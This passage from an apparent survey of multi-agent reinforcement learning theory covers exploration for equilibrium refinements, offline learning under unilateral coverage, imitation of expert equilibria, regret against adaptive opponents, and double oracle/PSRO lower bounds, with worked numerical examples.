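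Balanced exploration also helps less when reaching a situation requires mistakes by the opponent. In the Balanced CFR algorithm of Bai and colleagues, one player explores while the other keeps to its current policy. Suppose five of the ten choices belong to the opponent, who makes each required move with probability 1/100. In a full tree, the exploring player gets its own five choices right once in 32 episodes, but the opponent's choices multiply the probability of reaching the situation by 10^-10. The 100 visits then take about 3 × 10^13 episodes. This doesn't weaken the algorithm's guarantee, because the Nash gap gives these situations equally little weight. Both players could explore on the way to the situation and return to their current policies once there, which would remove the factor of 10^-10.

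Hidden information complicates both joint exploration and resets, because the learner also has to decide how likely each position in an information set should be. In the small poker game, player 1 holds a low card for one bet in four at equilibrium, which makes player 2 indifferent between matching and folding. If training instead started just after a bet, with high and low cards equally likely, matching would earn 0 on average and folding would lose one coin, so player 2 would learn to match every bet. Player 1 could exploit this by betting only with a high card.

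Resets are also not always possible. A program can restore a saved position in a computer game, but nobody can return a market or a human negotiator to an earlier state.

### Computing refinements of known games

Research on computing refinements has mostly assumed that the rules are known. Miltersen and Sørensen modified the standard linear program for two-player zero-sum games so that it computes a sequential equilibrium. For the trembling-hand refinements, a program can solve the game with a small minimum probability ξ, but the values that theory guarantees to be small enough are too small for ordinary computer arithmetic.

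Farina, Gatti and Sandholm avoided this problem in *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games* (2018) by starting with a larger ξ. Their program solves the game, then checks whether the solution's structure stays optimal as ξ goes to zero. If it doesn't, it halves ξ and tries again. The program solves games with tens of thousands of positions in a few minutes.

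Earlier work also listed as unknown whether an efficient method exists for finding proper equilibria, in which worse mistakes must be less likely. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) gives one for two-player zero-sum games. ChatGPT contributed substantially to the paper's main theorem and its proof.

Larger games need methods that improve a policy over repeated passes through the game tree. Kroer and colleagues give every action a fixed minimum probability ξ and let an ordinary equilibrium algorithm distribute the rest. With two actions and ξ = 0.01, for example, each action gets 0.01 plus a share of the remaining 0.98. They report that the method plays much better in rarely reached information sets and converges about as fast as algorithms for ordinary Nash equilibria. But because ξ never shrinks, the method finds an equilibrium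 of the modified game, which only approximates a refinement of the original game's equilibrium.

Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò (2024), in *Learning Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Sequential Games*, shrink the trembles to zero during the computation. They also add a small reward for randomising, which gives each modified game a unique equilibrium that the algorithm can follow as the game changes. The reward has to vanish faster than the trembles, or the limit may not be a perfect equilibrium.

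After T passes, their algorithm has a Nash gap of order 1/√T. It also converges to an extensive-form perfect equilibrium, but they could not prove how fast. That question was open even for one-step games.

To test off-path play, Bernasconi and colleagues calculate how much a player could gain by deviating at each information set, assuming play has reached it, and average this over all information sets. On two small poker games and the card game Goofspiel, their algorithm scored far better by this measure than CFR or methods with fixed trembles. It also had the smallest Nash gap, the ordinary measure of accuracy, in both poker games. The number of passes isn't a sample count, because each pass uses the game's exact rules and covers the whole game tree.

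Refinements may also help programs that, during play, recompute their policy for the part of the game they have reached. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) reports such an improvement.

### Samples needed when the game is unknown

A search of the literature up to November 2026 found no lower bound specific to learning sequential or trembling-hand perfect equilibria from samples. Lower bounds for exact Nash equilibria also apply to both kinds, because every equilibrium of either kind is a Nash equilibrium.

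Learning to play well in every situation can take far more episodes than reaching a small Nash gap. Suppose a game reaches a certain state only through a chance event with probability p, and one of two actions there earns 1 while the other earns 0. A learner cannot tell which action is better until it reaches that state, and nothing it does makes the event more likely. Any learner that must play each episode from the start therefore needs on the order of 1/p episodes to do better than guessing.

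No bound that depends only on ε and the numbers of states, steps and actions can cover the episodes needed to learn good play in every state, because p, the probability of reaching the rare state, can be arbitrarily small. If p is one in a billion, the learner needs about a billion episodes. The usual bounds don't depend on p because a wrong guess in the rare state adds only a billionth to the Nash gap. A learner that can start from that state needs to try only one of the two actions, once.

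## Learning from fixed records of play

A learner that has only a record of earlier play can't use trembles or resets to fill the gaps in its data. Some gaps are harmless, and which ones matter depends on whether the learner faces an opponent.

### What one agent needs

Suppose a driver must choose among three routes using records of past trips, each scored between 0 and 1. Route A appears 10,000 times with an average of 0.7, route B appears four times with an average of 0.9, and route C never appears. Route B has the best average, but four good trips may be luck. A pessimistic learner subtracts from each average a margin of error that shrinks with more records, such as 1/√N for a route with N trips. Route A then scores 0.69, route B scores 0.4, and route C gets the lowest possible score of 0, so the driver takes route A.

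If the margins are valid, the chosen route is worse than the best route by at most twice the best route's margin. The driver therefore needs many records of only the best route. Similarly, for a single agent acting over many steps, the record needs to cover only one optimal policy.

### One missing payoff

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, prove that data covering only the equilibrium strategies is not enough to learn an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Their example uses two possible games that differ in one cell. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, which the column player tries to minimize.

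| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Row 2 | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

The record never contains row 2 with column 1, and it contains the other three cells equally often. The only equilibrium is row 1 with column 1 in game 1 and row 2 with column 2 in game 2. The record covers both of these cells, so the learner knows the equilibrium payoffs in either game, but it can't tell which game it is in.

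Let p be the probability that the learner's policy gives to row 1, and q the probability that it gives to column 1. In game 1, the row player can earn 0.5 − 0.25q by switching to row 1, and the column player can hold the row player to 0.25p by switching to column 1. In game 2, the row player can earn 0.75 + 0.25q with row 2, and the column player can hold the row player to 0.75 − 0.25p with column 2. The Nash gap, which here adds the two players' possible gains, is at least the difference between these amounts:

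gap in game 1 ≥ 0.5 − 0.25(p + q)

gap in game 2 ≥ 0.25(p + q).

The two bounds add up to 0.5, so the gap is at least 0.25 in one of the games, and no learner can guarantee a smaller gap, however much data it has. Choosing p = q = 1/2 makes the gap exactly 0.25 in both games.

The driver could ignore route C because the record was sure to include the best route, and comparing recorded routes was enough to find it. In the two games, comparing recorded cells doesn't reveal the equilibrium, because whether row 1 is a best response to column 1 depends on the payoff of row 2 against column 1, which wasn't recorded.

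### Covering every deviation by one player

Cui and Du show that the record must also cover what happens when one player keeps to equilibrium and the other does anything, a condition called unilateral coverage. In their example, only one required cell is missing, so even a small violation can make learning impossible. The example extends to games with more actions and more steps.

To measure coverage, take any combination of step, state and joint action, and find the highest probability with which it can occur when one player keeps to equilibrium. Then divide by the probability that it occurs in a recorded episode:

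C* = max of [ probability under a deviation by one player / probability in the record ].

The maximum is over all such combinations and all deviations by either player. If the game has several equilibria, C* is the smallest of their maxima. In game 1, a record that contains the three required cells equally often has C* = 3. If row 2 with column 1 appears only once in 1,000 episodes, C* is at least 1,000, and if it never appears, C* is infinite.

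Unilateral coverage can require much less than a complete payoff table. If two players have 100 actions each and neither randomises at equilibrium, the record only has to contain the equilibrium's row and column, which is 199 of the 10,000 cells. In rock-paper-scissors, however, equilibrium play uses every action, so the record has to contain all nine cells.

Long games are harder to cover. Suppose a player makes ten choices among three actions, and each sequence of choices leads to a different final state when the opponent plays a deterministic equilibrium policy. A deviating player can reach any of the 3^10 = 59,049 final states with certainty. No record can contain all of them with a frequency above 1/59,049, so C* is at least 59,049 even for the best possible record. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats full coverage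 of a policy and its unilateral deviations as infeasible in large games. Its method searches for policies that seem close to equilibrium in the data and favours those with more certain estimates.

Unilateral coverage is a minimal condition for a class of games as a whole, but some individual games can be solved with less. For example, if row 1 gives a payoff of 1 in both columns and no payoff can exceed 1, row 1 is an equilibrium policy whatever the payoffs in row 2, so a record of row 1 is enough.

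A learner may also need only a few records of a clearly bad deviation. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) gives a one-step example with two recording frequencies, p₁ and a much smaller p₂. The standard bound based on unilateral coverage is 1/(p₂ε²) samples, but a sharper analysis reduces this to the larger of 1/p₂ and 1/(p₁ε²). With p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the requirement falls from ten million samples to 20,000, ignoring constants.

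### Pessimism for two players

Under unilateral coverage, Cui and Du's algorithm finds an approximate Nash equilibrium by being pessimistic on behalf of each player separately. It works backwards from the last step and does the following in every state:

1. For each joint action, it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state from the record.
2. It subtracts a margin of error to get a low estimate for player 1, and adds one to get a high estimate for player 2, who wants player 1's reward to be small. Without any data, the estimates are the lowest and highest possible values.
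3. It solves the one-step game with the low estimates and gives player 1 its equilibrium policy there. It solves a second game with the high estimates to find player 2's policy.

In the simplest version, the margin after N records is of order H/√N. With high probability, player 1 earns at least the low estimate against any opponent. The remaining error is at most about twice the sum of the margins along the path of play when player 1 uses the true equilibrium policy and player 2 uses the policy from the low-estimate game. Only player 2 deviates from the equilibrium here, so unilateral coverage ensures that the record contains the situations along that path.

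Pessimism can do badly without coverage. In the example with the missing cell, the low estimate for that cell is 0 and the high estimate is 1. Player 1 therefore chooses row 1, as it would in game 1, and player 2 chooses column 2, as it would in game 2. The gap is 0.5 in both games, twice the gap from mixing evenly.

A refined version of the algorithm has an error of order

√(C* S A B H³ / n)

after n recorded episodes, where A and B are the players' numbers of actions. With S = 100, H = 10, ten actions each and C* = 1,000, the formula gives ten billion episodes for an error of 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the guarantee only starts at C* S A B H⁴ episodes, which is 100 billion here. The error at that point is about 0.3.

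Cui and Du compare this with a lower bound for single-agent problems and find that the dependence on C*, S and H is optimal. The factor AB arises because an equilibrium may require randomising. It disappears in games where players move in turn, because some equilibrium then needs no randomising. Cui and Du leave open whether AB can be reduced in other games. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) replaces AB with A + B, using a modified coverage coefficient, and shows that the resulting rate is the best possible. The result holds at every accuracy and does not require a large minimum number of records.

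### Staying close to a reference policy

The error in these bounds shrinks like 1/√n. Two recent papers get a faster rate for a modified game, which penalises each player for moving away from a fixed reference policy, such as a pretrained language model or a record of human play. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy, divided by a number η, so a larger η allows larger departures.

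*Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) proves that the error shrinks like 1/n in one-step games of this kind. With n = 10,000 records, and ignoring constants, the error is 0.0001 instead of the 0.01 that a 1/√n rate would give. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to games with several steps. Neither method needs pessimism. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) applies the same approach outside zero-sum games.

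The faster rate comes from the shape of the penalty. A player's best response gives each action a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(η × estimated value),

which changes smoothly with the estimates. Near a smooth maximum, a small mistake in the policy costs an amount proportional to its square. Estimates with errors of order 1/√n therefore lead to losses of order 1/n. In an ordinary game, by contrast, a tiny error can make a player switch completely from one action to another, and the loss is proportional to the error.

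These results measure the gap in the game with the penalty, which can differ greatly from the gap in the original game. Suppose one of two actions has a payoff 1 higher than the other, but its probability under the reference is only 0.001. With η = 1, the player's best response raises this probability only to about 0.0027, so the player's expected payoff in the original game is still almost 1 lower than if they always chose the better action. A larger η reduces this loss but makes the policy more sensitive to errors in the estimates.

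Both papers still assume unilateral coverage. In the penalised game, equilibrium play gives positive probability to every action the reference policy uses. A learner that estimates each joint action separately therefore needs a record of every joint action the two reference policies could produce, although rare ones carry less weight in the bound.

Computing an exact equilibrium at every step can also be impractical. Both papers offer a self-play method that avoids this but adds an error of order 1/√T after T rounds of updates. Matching a statistical error of 0.0001 could take about 100 million rounds, which require computation but no new records.

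### Copying experts

Records sometimes come from experts who already play an equilibrium, and imitation learning tries to reproduce their behaviour without knowing the rewards. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, copies the frequency of each action in each recorded state. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, study a mediator that learns to recommend actions from expert examples, like a navigation app that recommends routes to drivers. They measure success in two ways. The value gap is how much less a player earns when everyone follows the learned recommendations than when everyone follows the expert's. The regret gap is the most a player could gain by disobeying the learned recommendations, minus the most a player could gain by disobeying the expert's.

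Cloning can make the value gap small. If the average copying error in the states the expert visits is ε, the gap is at most on the order of εH². With H = 10 and ε = 0.001, this bound is about 0.1, ignoring constants.

The regret gap can stay large even if the copy is perfect in every recorded state. Suppose player 1 earns 0.5 per step on a main road for ten steps, at player 2's expense. Player 1 could instead turn onto a side road at the first step, earning nothing for that step and then 1 per step unless player 2 blocks the road. The expert in player 2's role would always block it, so the expert in player 1's role never turns, and the record contains no blocking. If the copy of player 2 doesn't block the side road, player 1 can earn 9 by turning instead of 5 by staying.

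Tang and colleagues prove that the regret gap can be of order H even when the learner exactly matches how often the expert visits each state and takes each action there. An infinite record wouldn't help, because it would still contain only the states that the expert's play reaches.

In the game they use for the proof, a learner who knew where each action leads could steer play back to states that the experts visited. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) prevents this with a zero-sum game in which every joint action in an unrecorded state leads to a different new state, and the unknown rewards determine which player each new state favours. For every algorithm that learns only from a record, some game of this kind leaves a gap proportional to the effective length of the game, even with infinite data and known transitions.

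### Deviations that experts would punish

Freihaut and colleagues also give a positive result for cloning, which depends on how well the record covers best responses to the copied policies. They leave open whether a weaker condition might suffice, such as covering only deviations that do no worse than equilibrium play against the experts. A sensible opponent would avoid all other deviations, so the record may not need to cover them.

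*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* shows that this is not enough, using a game with three states. In the first state, player 2 chooses between a safe state, where both players earn nothing, and a room where they play a version of matching pennies. Against an expert, player 2 would lose 1 on average in the room, so they stay out. A learner who has only seen expert play therefore doesn't know how player 1 should randomise in the room, and player 2 may gain by entering against the learner.

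The coefficient C_max covers this case. It is the largest ratio between how often a state occurs when a player uses a best response to some policy, even a bad one, against the other player's expert policy, and how often it occurs in the record. The proof uses two slightly different versions of matching pennies, which take on the order of 1/ε² visits to the room to tell apart. If the room appears once in C_max recorded episodes, any method needs at least on the order of

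C_max / ε² episodes.

With C_max = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 episodes. If the room never appears in the records, then for any method there is some game where the gap stays above (H − 1)/60.

Cloning achieves the same dependence on ε, so no other method of learning from the record can improve that part of the rate. But cloning's upper bound also contains the square of C_max and powers of H, S and the number of actions, so the two bounds can still be far apart.

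### Asking the experts what they would do

An interactive learner can take play to an unfamiliar state and ask the experts how they would act there. Tang and colleagues give an algorithm that queries the experts under every possible deviation, where a deviation specifies a response to each recommendation in each state. The algorithm needs no coverage condition, but the number of deviations grows exponentially with the number of states. With two actions, a player has 2^20, or about a million, deviations in a game with ten states and about 10^60 in a game with 100 states.

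Freihaut and colleagues avoid listing all the deviations. Their algorithm MAIL-BRO assumes access to a best-response oracle, an outside program that can compute a best response to any copied policy. The players follow these responses, and the learner asks the experts what they would do in the states that come up. MURMAIL works without the oracle by sending the opponent to states where the copied policy and the expert's policy differ most.

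MAIL-WARM, from *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, collects the necessary coverage before it starts copying:

1. One player follows the expert policy, while the other practises reaching each state at each step. The game's rewards play no part in this.
2. The practising player replays the policies it has learned, and the learner records what the expert does in the states they reach.
3. The learner clones the expert from this record, then repeats the procedure with the roles swapped.

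The resulting record covers deviations by one player at a time, except in states that are very hard to reach against the expert. Mistakes in those states have little effect on the Nash gap. The last column of the table is for S = 100, H = 10, ten actions per player, ε = 1 and C_max = 1,000, without constants or logarithms. A is the larger number of actions, and H is the effective length in games with no fixed end.

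| Method | Access to experts | Expert data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | record only | H⁴ S A C_max² / ε² | 10^13 |
| Lower bound for any method | record only | C_max / ε² | 1,000 |
| MAIL-BRO | queries, plus a best-response oracle | H⁴ S A² / ε⁴ | 10^8 |
| MURMAIL | queries | H¹² S⁴ A⁵ / ε⁸ | 10^25 |
| MAIL-WARM | queries | H⁷ S³ A³ / ε² | 10^16 |

The bounds for interactive methods do not contain C_max. In this example, cloning still has a smaller bound than MAIL-WARM unless C_max exceeds about 30,000. At ε = 0.1, MAIL-WARM's bound rises to 10^18 and MURMAIL's to 10^33.

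In experiments on a 3 × 3 grid where two players race to a goal, the Nash gap from cloning stayed constant as the data grew, even when the record mixed several equilibria to improve coverage. MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM reduced the gap with more queries, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer than MURMAIL.

In practice, querying requires experts who can say what they would do in positions they normally avoid. The copy also includes any empty threats in the experts' policies, since a Nash equilibrium may contain them.

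### Copying in games with similar states

The lower bound for recorded data assumes that recorded states give no information about unrecorded ones. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, study linear Markov games, where a small set of features describes how states resemble each other. Their coverage coefficient compares features instead of individual states. This coefficient can be finite even when C_max is infinite, if the unrecorded states have features similar to those of recorded ones.

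The features must still distinguish situations that require different behaviour. If every state and action had the same single feature, the coefficient would be 1, its smallest possible value, but the features could represent very few games.

In the same grid game, Viano and colleagues tried cloning with three sets of features. It failed with a separate feature for each state and action and with 80 features based on the players' relative positions, but succeeded with 262 features from a linear neural network. All three versions fitted the training data perfectly, so the fit couldn't be used to tell which ones an opponent could exploit. Their interactive algorithm succeeded with the first two sets. It needs H⁷d⁴/ε² expert queries, up to logarithmic factors and a bound on the size of the game's parameters, where d is the number of features. This count doesn't depend on the number of states.

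Viano and colleagues also built a neural-network version, with programs that play perfectly serving as the experts. In noughts and crosses, it reduced the Nash gap to near zero, while cloning did not. In Connect Four, where computing the exact gap is impractical, they measured how often the imitator won when playing first.

| Opponent | Interactive copying | Cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | 21% | 0% |
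| Solver, noise level 1 | 32% | 0% |
| Solver, noise level 3 | 81% | 21% |
| Solver, noise level 5 | 97% | 54% |

The first player can force a win in Connect Four, so a perfect copy would win every game. Interactive copying is much better than cloning here, but an opponent trained against it still wins or draws 79% of games.

### Judging exploitability from the copying error

Engineers can measure how closely a copy matches the experts and may want to infer from this how exploitable the copy is. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, show that some common error measures are unsuitable for this. One compares only how often the copy and the experts visit each state. In their three-state cooperative game, the experts earn an average of 2/3 per step. A copy in which one player always chooses the wrong action visits every state exactly as often but loses 1 per step.

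Comparing both states and actions avoids this problem if the experts visit every state. With exact frequencies, the copy is then the experts' equilibrium. If the experts never visit some states, the gap can again be proportional to the length of the game.

When the copy is only approximately right, even the best-case Nash gap is hard to compute. Bergerault and colleagues consider all policies whose frequencies differ from those of some equilibrium by a given amount. Finding the smallest Nash gap among these policies is PPAD-hard, even for a known one-step game with two players. A program that could do it efficiently could also find which actions an equilibrium uses, and from there the equilibrium itself.

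A program can still quickly test a particular copy in a known one-step game by computing each player's best response and the resulting gap. The theorem concerns the exact best case for a given copying error, so looser bounds may be easy to compute.

Such bounds exist when the experts' policies are dominant, meaning that each is a best response whatever the other players do. With n players and a discount factor γ, a copying error of ε_BC then gives a Nash gap of at most

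2n ε_BC / (1 − γ)².

Here ε_BC is the copying error for the player copied least accurately, measured as the average difference between the copied and expert action probabilities in the states that the experts visit. For two players and an effective length of ten steps, keeping the gap below 1 requires an error of at most 0.0025. If the policies are not dominant, the bound has an extra term for how much a best response can change when the other players' policies change slightly. Penalties that smooth the best responses can reduce this term, but in some games it is so large that the bound is useless for any copying error above zero.

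## Opponents that adapt or were absent from training

Outside training, a learner may face players who never learned the equilibrium policies or who change their play between episodes. It then controls only its own player and has to do as well as it can against them.

Two standards are common for judging how well a learner does. The stricter one, used to define regret, compares the learner with the best fixed policy in hindsight. The weaker one compares it with the minimax value, the most a player can guarantee itself on average whatever the opponent does. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is the value of the game.

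*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) illustrates the difference between achieving the minimax value and having low regret with a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock for the first half of the rounds and paper for the second. Over 1,000 rounds, a player who always chose paper would win 500 and tie 500. Uniform random play wins and loses equally often on average, so it achieves the minimax value of zero but has a regret of 500. In one-step games, no-regret algorithms come close to the score of the best fixed strategy against any opponent. In Markov games, this can take exponentially many episodes.

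### An opponent with a password

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, study a learner that sees the states and its own rewards but not its opponent's actions. For every number of steps H (two or more) and every number of episodes K, they construct a two-player zero-sum game in which any algorithm's regret against the best fixed policy is at least on the order of

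min(√(2^H K), K).

Until K reaches about 2^H, the regret grows in proportion to K, so the learner's average result stays well below that of the best policy. For H = 60, this lasts about 10^18 episodes, or over 36,000 years at a million episodes per second. The game is tiny, with at most two states at each step, two actions for the learner and four for the opponent.

The difficulty comes from a password of H bits, which the opponent fixes before the first episode. The opponent also draws a new random string of bits in each episode. At every step, the learner sees a label, 0 or 1, and chooses between two actions. The right action is the current bit of the password, flipped if the label is 1. Until the learner makes a mistake, each new label is the next bit of the random string. After a mistake, each new label is the opposite of that bit. The labels look like coin flips in both cases, so they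 don't reveal whether the learner has made a mistake. The learner can tell only from the final reward, which is high only if all H actions were right.

The learner therefore faces a bandit problem with 2^H arms, one for each possible password. The opponent never changes the password, so a learner who knew it could earn the high reward in every episode.

Self-play algorithms such as V-learning don't face this problem, because their designer controls both players and neither tries to hide anything from the other.

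### Matching the minimax value

Against the weaker standard, Tian and colleagues give an algorithm, V-OL, that works against any opponent. After K episodes, for large enough K, its total shortfall from the minimax value is at most on the order of

H² (S A_1)^(1/3) K^(2/3),

up to logarithms, where A_1 is the learner's own number of actions. The opponents' actions don't appear in the formula because V-OL, like V-learning, doesn't estimate the effects of joint actions. It couldn't do so anyway, since even unlimited data wouldn't reveal the transition probabilities of actions it can't see.

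With S = 100, H = 10 and ten actions, the average shortfall per episode is 1,000/K^(1/3), ignoring constants. Getting it down to 1 takes a billion episodes, and 0.1 takes a trillion. Halving the shortfall takes eight times as many episodes, compared with four times for a method whose regret grows like √K. It is an open question whether a learner that can't see its opponents' actions can achieve regret that grows more slowly than K^(2/3).

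V-OL updates its values and policies much as V-learning does but gives recent visits more weight. The t-th visit to a state has weight (GH + 1)/(GH + t). V-learning uses G = 1, but with that value the bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to K, so it guarantees nothing. A larger G reduces the error from outdated estimates but increases the noise. In the example with a billion episodes, the best choice is G = 10, which gives the thousandth visit to a state a weight of about 9%, compared with 1% in V-learning.

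### When the opponent's actions or policies are visible

The password trick depends on hidden actions, but the problem remains even when the learner sees every action. Liu and colleagues work out which further information would help. Their table of cases measures the learner's regret against either all Markov policies, a relatively small class, or all history-dependent policies, a far larger one. "Exponential" means regret at least on the order of min(K, 2^H), in some cases divided by H.

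| Learner competes with | Opponent chooses from | Regret if the learner sees only actions | Regret if the opponent reveals its policy after each episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov policies (small class) | all policies (large class) | exponential | √(H⁴ S² A_1 A_2 K) |
| All policies (large class) | N policies (small class) | exponential | √(H⁴ S² A_1 A_2 K) + √(N H³ S A_1 A_2 K) + N H √K |
| All policies (large class) | all Markov policies (large class) | exponential | exponential |

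If the learner sees only actions, the regret can be exponential even when the opponent plays the same policy in every episode, as long as that policy can depend on earlier steps. In the proof, the opponent's action determines the next state at every second step. Such an opponent can then imitate any environment with a hidden state, including one that checks a password. Opponents without memory can cause the same problem by drawing one of H Markov policies at random before each episode, because the learner doesn't know which one was drawn.

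When the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, the learner can work out how its alternatives would have done. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues treats every candidate policy as an arm of a bandit. After each episode, it uses the transition probabilities learned so far, plus a bonus for rarely tried actions, to estimate what each candidate would have earned against the revealed policy. It then shifts probability towards the candidates with higher estimates. With S = 100, H = 10 and ten actions per player, the formula gives an average regret of 1 after ten billion episodes. If the opponent has ten policies, also competing with history-dependent policies adds only about 10% to the regret.

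The exponential bound with revealed policies comes from a simple game. There is one state, each player has two actions, and the learner earns 1 if it matches the opponent's action at the last step. In every episode, the opponent picks all H of its actions in advance by flipping coins, so no learner can earn more than 1/2 on average. With H = 41 and 1,000 episodes, the opponent's sequence of first 40 actions almost certainly never repeats, so a policy chosen in hindsight can use that sequence to look up the last action and earn 1 every time. The learner's regret against that policy is about 500, but no learner could have avoided it, and the policy would do no better than chance in the next episode. This bound is a reason to choose a different benchmark, whereas the password bound describes a loss that a better-informed player would avoid.

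Computation is also an obstacle in all these cases. In the example, the algorithm has to update a weight for each of the 10^1000 deterministic Markov policies. Liu and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can keep regret low in general, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. This holds even if the learner knows the game and the opponent reveals its policies, which it draws at random from a small known set.

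### Learning to cooperate with a partner who also learns

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, show that a partner with shared goals can be just as hard to deal with as an opponent. In their setting, two players, Alice and Bob, repeat a one-step game forever. Alice knows the payoffs and has to learn only how Bob plays.

Loftin and Oliehoek use adaptive regret, which compares Alice's long-run average payoff with what she would have earned if she had played the best fixed action from the start and Bob had responded to it. Ordinary regret is the wrong measure here because it is calculated as if Bob would have done the same whatever Alice did.

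Some partners make low adaptive regret impossible by never forgiving a mistake. Suppose Alice's payoffs are as follows.

| | Bob plays 1 | Bob plays 2 | Bob plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible Bob plays 1 until Alice first plays 2, and then plays 3 forever. Another plays 2 until Alice first plays 1, and then plays 3 forever. Alice's first move determines whether she earns 2 or 1 from then on, and she has to make it before she knows anything about Bob. The best she can do is flip a coin, which earns 1.5 on average against either Bob.

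To exclude such partners, Loftin and Oliehoek assume that Bob is open-ended, meaning that if Alice commits to an action, her long-run average payoff approaches the same number whatever has happened before. Earlier algorithms with guarantees need a stronger condition, which also limits how long Alice must try an action before she can judge it. Many ordinary learners violate that condition. In fictitious play, for example, Bob responds to the average of all Alice's past actions. If she has played 1 a million times and then switches to 2, she earns nothing for a million rounds before Bob follows.

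Being open-ended turns out not to be enough. In a game with N actions where both players earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise, every learning algorithm has an adaptive regret of at least about

½ × ((N − 2)/N)²

against some open-ended Bob. This is 0.32 for ten actions and approaches 1/2 as N grows. Since the payoffs are long-run averages, more rounds don't reduce it.

The proof designs Bob's strategy around Alice's algorithm. Suppose first that she always settles on one action eventually. Bob picks the action she is least likely to settle on, which with N = 10 has probability at most 1/10. He plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on, he matches his chosen action whenever she has just played it, and otherwise continues at random. If she has settled on any other action, she earns 0.1 per round forever. She therefore averages at most about 0.2, while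 committing to Bob's chosen action would have earned her 1.

If Alice instead never stops switching, Bob calculates how long she is likely to keep playing her current action, plays at random for that long, and only then starts to match her. Alice nearly always switches too early and earns 0.1 per round, although she would have earned 1 by keeping to any action. If an algorithm decides at random whether to settle on one action, at least one of the two Bobs still causes enough regret to give the bound.

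This Bob knows Alice's algorithm and uses that knowledge to delay cooperation, which few real partners would do. For algorithms that may or may not settle, possibly no program can calculate his waiting times. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some program could learn to cooperate with every open-ended partner that is also a program. Their theorem shows that a willingness to cooperate and forgive is too weak an assumption to support a guarantee.

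They suggest assuming instead that Bob has a reason to adapt. One version requires him to use the simplest program among those that do best given his beliefs about Alice. If Bob is certain that Alice will play 1, his program would not include a threat, because always playing 1 earns the same with a shorter program. If he thinks she might play either action, a program that adapts to her could be worth its extra length.

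Another version limits Bob's level of reasoning. Players at level 0 don't adapt, and players at each higher level respond optimally to some mixture of lower levels. This limit would let Bob learn but might rule out the strange waiting strategies in the proof. Loftin and Oliehoek leave designing algorithms with guarantees under either assumption to future work.

### Training against a growing population

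Engineers often prepare a program for unfamiliar opponents by training it against many different ones. The double oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003, does this systematically for two-player zero-sum games. Each player starts with a single policy, and the method repeats these steps:

1. It finds a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game, in which each player may only mix the policies it has so far.
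2. For each player, it computes a best response in the full game to the other player's mix.
3. It adds these best responses to the players' populations, or stops if neither improves on the current equilibrium.

In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock, the best response is paper. In the restricted game with rock and paper, both players choose paper, and the best response to that is scissors. With all three actions available, the equilibrium is uniform random play, and the method stops.

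Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), introduced in 2017, extend the method to games that are too large for exact best responses. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains an approximate best response, and the payoffs of the restricted game come from matches between the policies. Researchers have used versions of PSRO for StarCraft and a variant of Stratego. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) states that tens or hundreds of iterations usually produce strong play even in very large games.

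Training may also fail to find a best response that exists, which makes the stopping rule unreliable. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) calls its result an "empirical equilibrium" for this reason. Its program stops when the value of the restricted game levels off and one side has no new policies to add. The exception is a defence that allows no captures, which is a true best response because no defence can do better.

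### How many policies the population may need

Every iteration includes a training run for each player, so the total sample count grows with the number of iterations. In the worst case, the population has to include every deterministic policy. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *XDO*, give a small example in which player 1 chooses one of two tables and both players then play rock-paper-scissors at it. Player 2's plan must specify a move for each table, so there are nine possible plans. In 122 of 150 runs with exact best responses, PSRO added all nine. With 20 tables, there would be about 3.5 billion plans.

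At that time, the proven upper and lower bounds on the number of iterations PSRO needs were far apart. In one family of games, chance selects one of 20 matching games with three actions each. PSRO is certain to finish within about seven billion iterations, but McAleer and colleagues proved only that some games in this family require at least 41.

Zhang and Sandholm then proved the first exponential lower bounds for double oracle. In their main example, two players simultaneously pick a number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the bigger number wins 1, or 2 if it is bigger by exactly one, and equal numbers tie. If the largest number in either population is 57, the best response is at most 58. The largest number can therefore rise by at most one per iteration, but the only equilibrium is for both players to pick n − 1.

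Players can pick such a number one binary digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. A game with 40 steps and a few states per step allows 2^40 possible numbers, or about a trillion. Starting from two random numbers, double oracle needs over 300 billion iterations on average.

This example depends heavily on the starting policies. If each population starts with a player who flips a coin for every digit, the best response is the highest number, and double oracle finds the equilibrium after one iteration. The bound therefore doesn't show that these games are hard for every population method.

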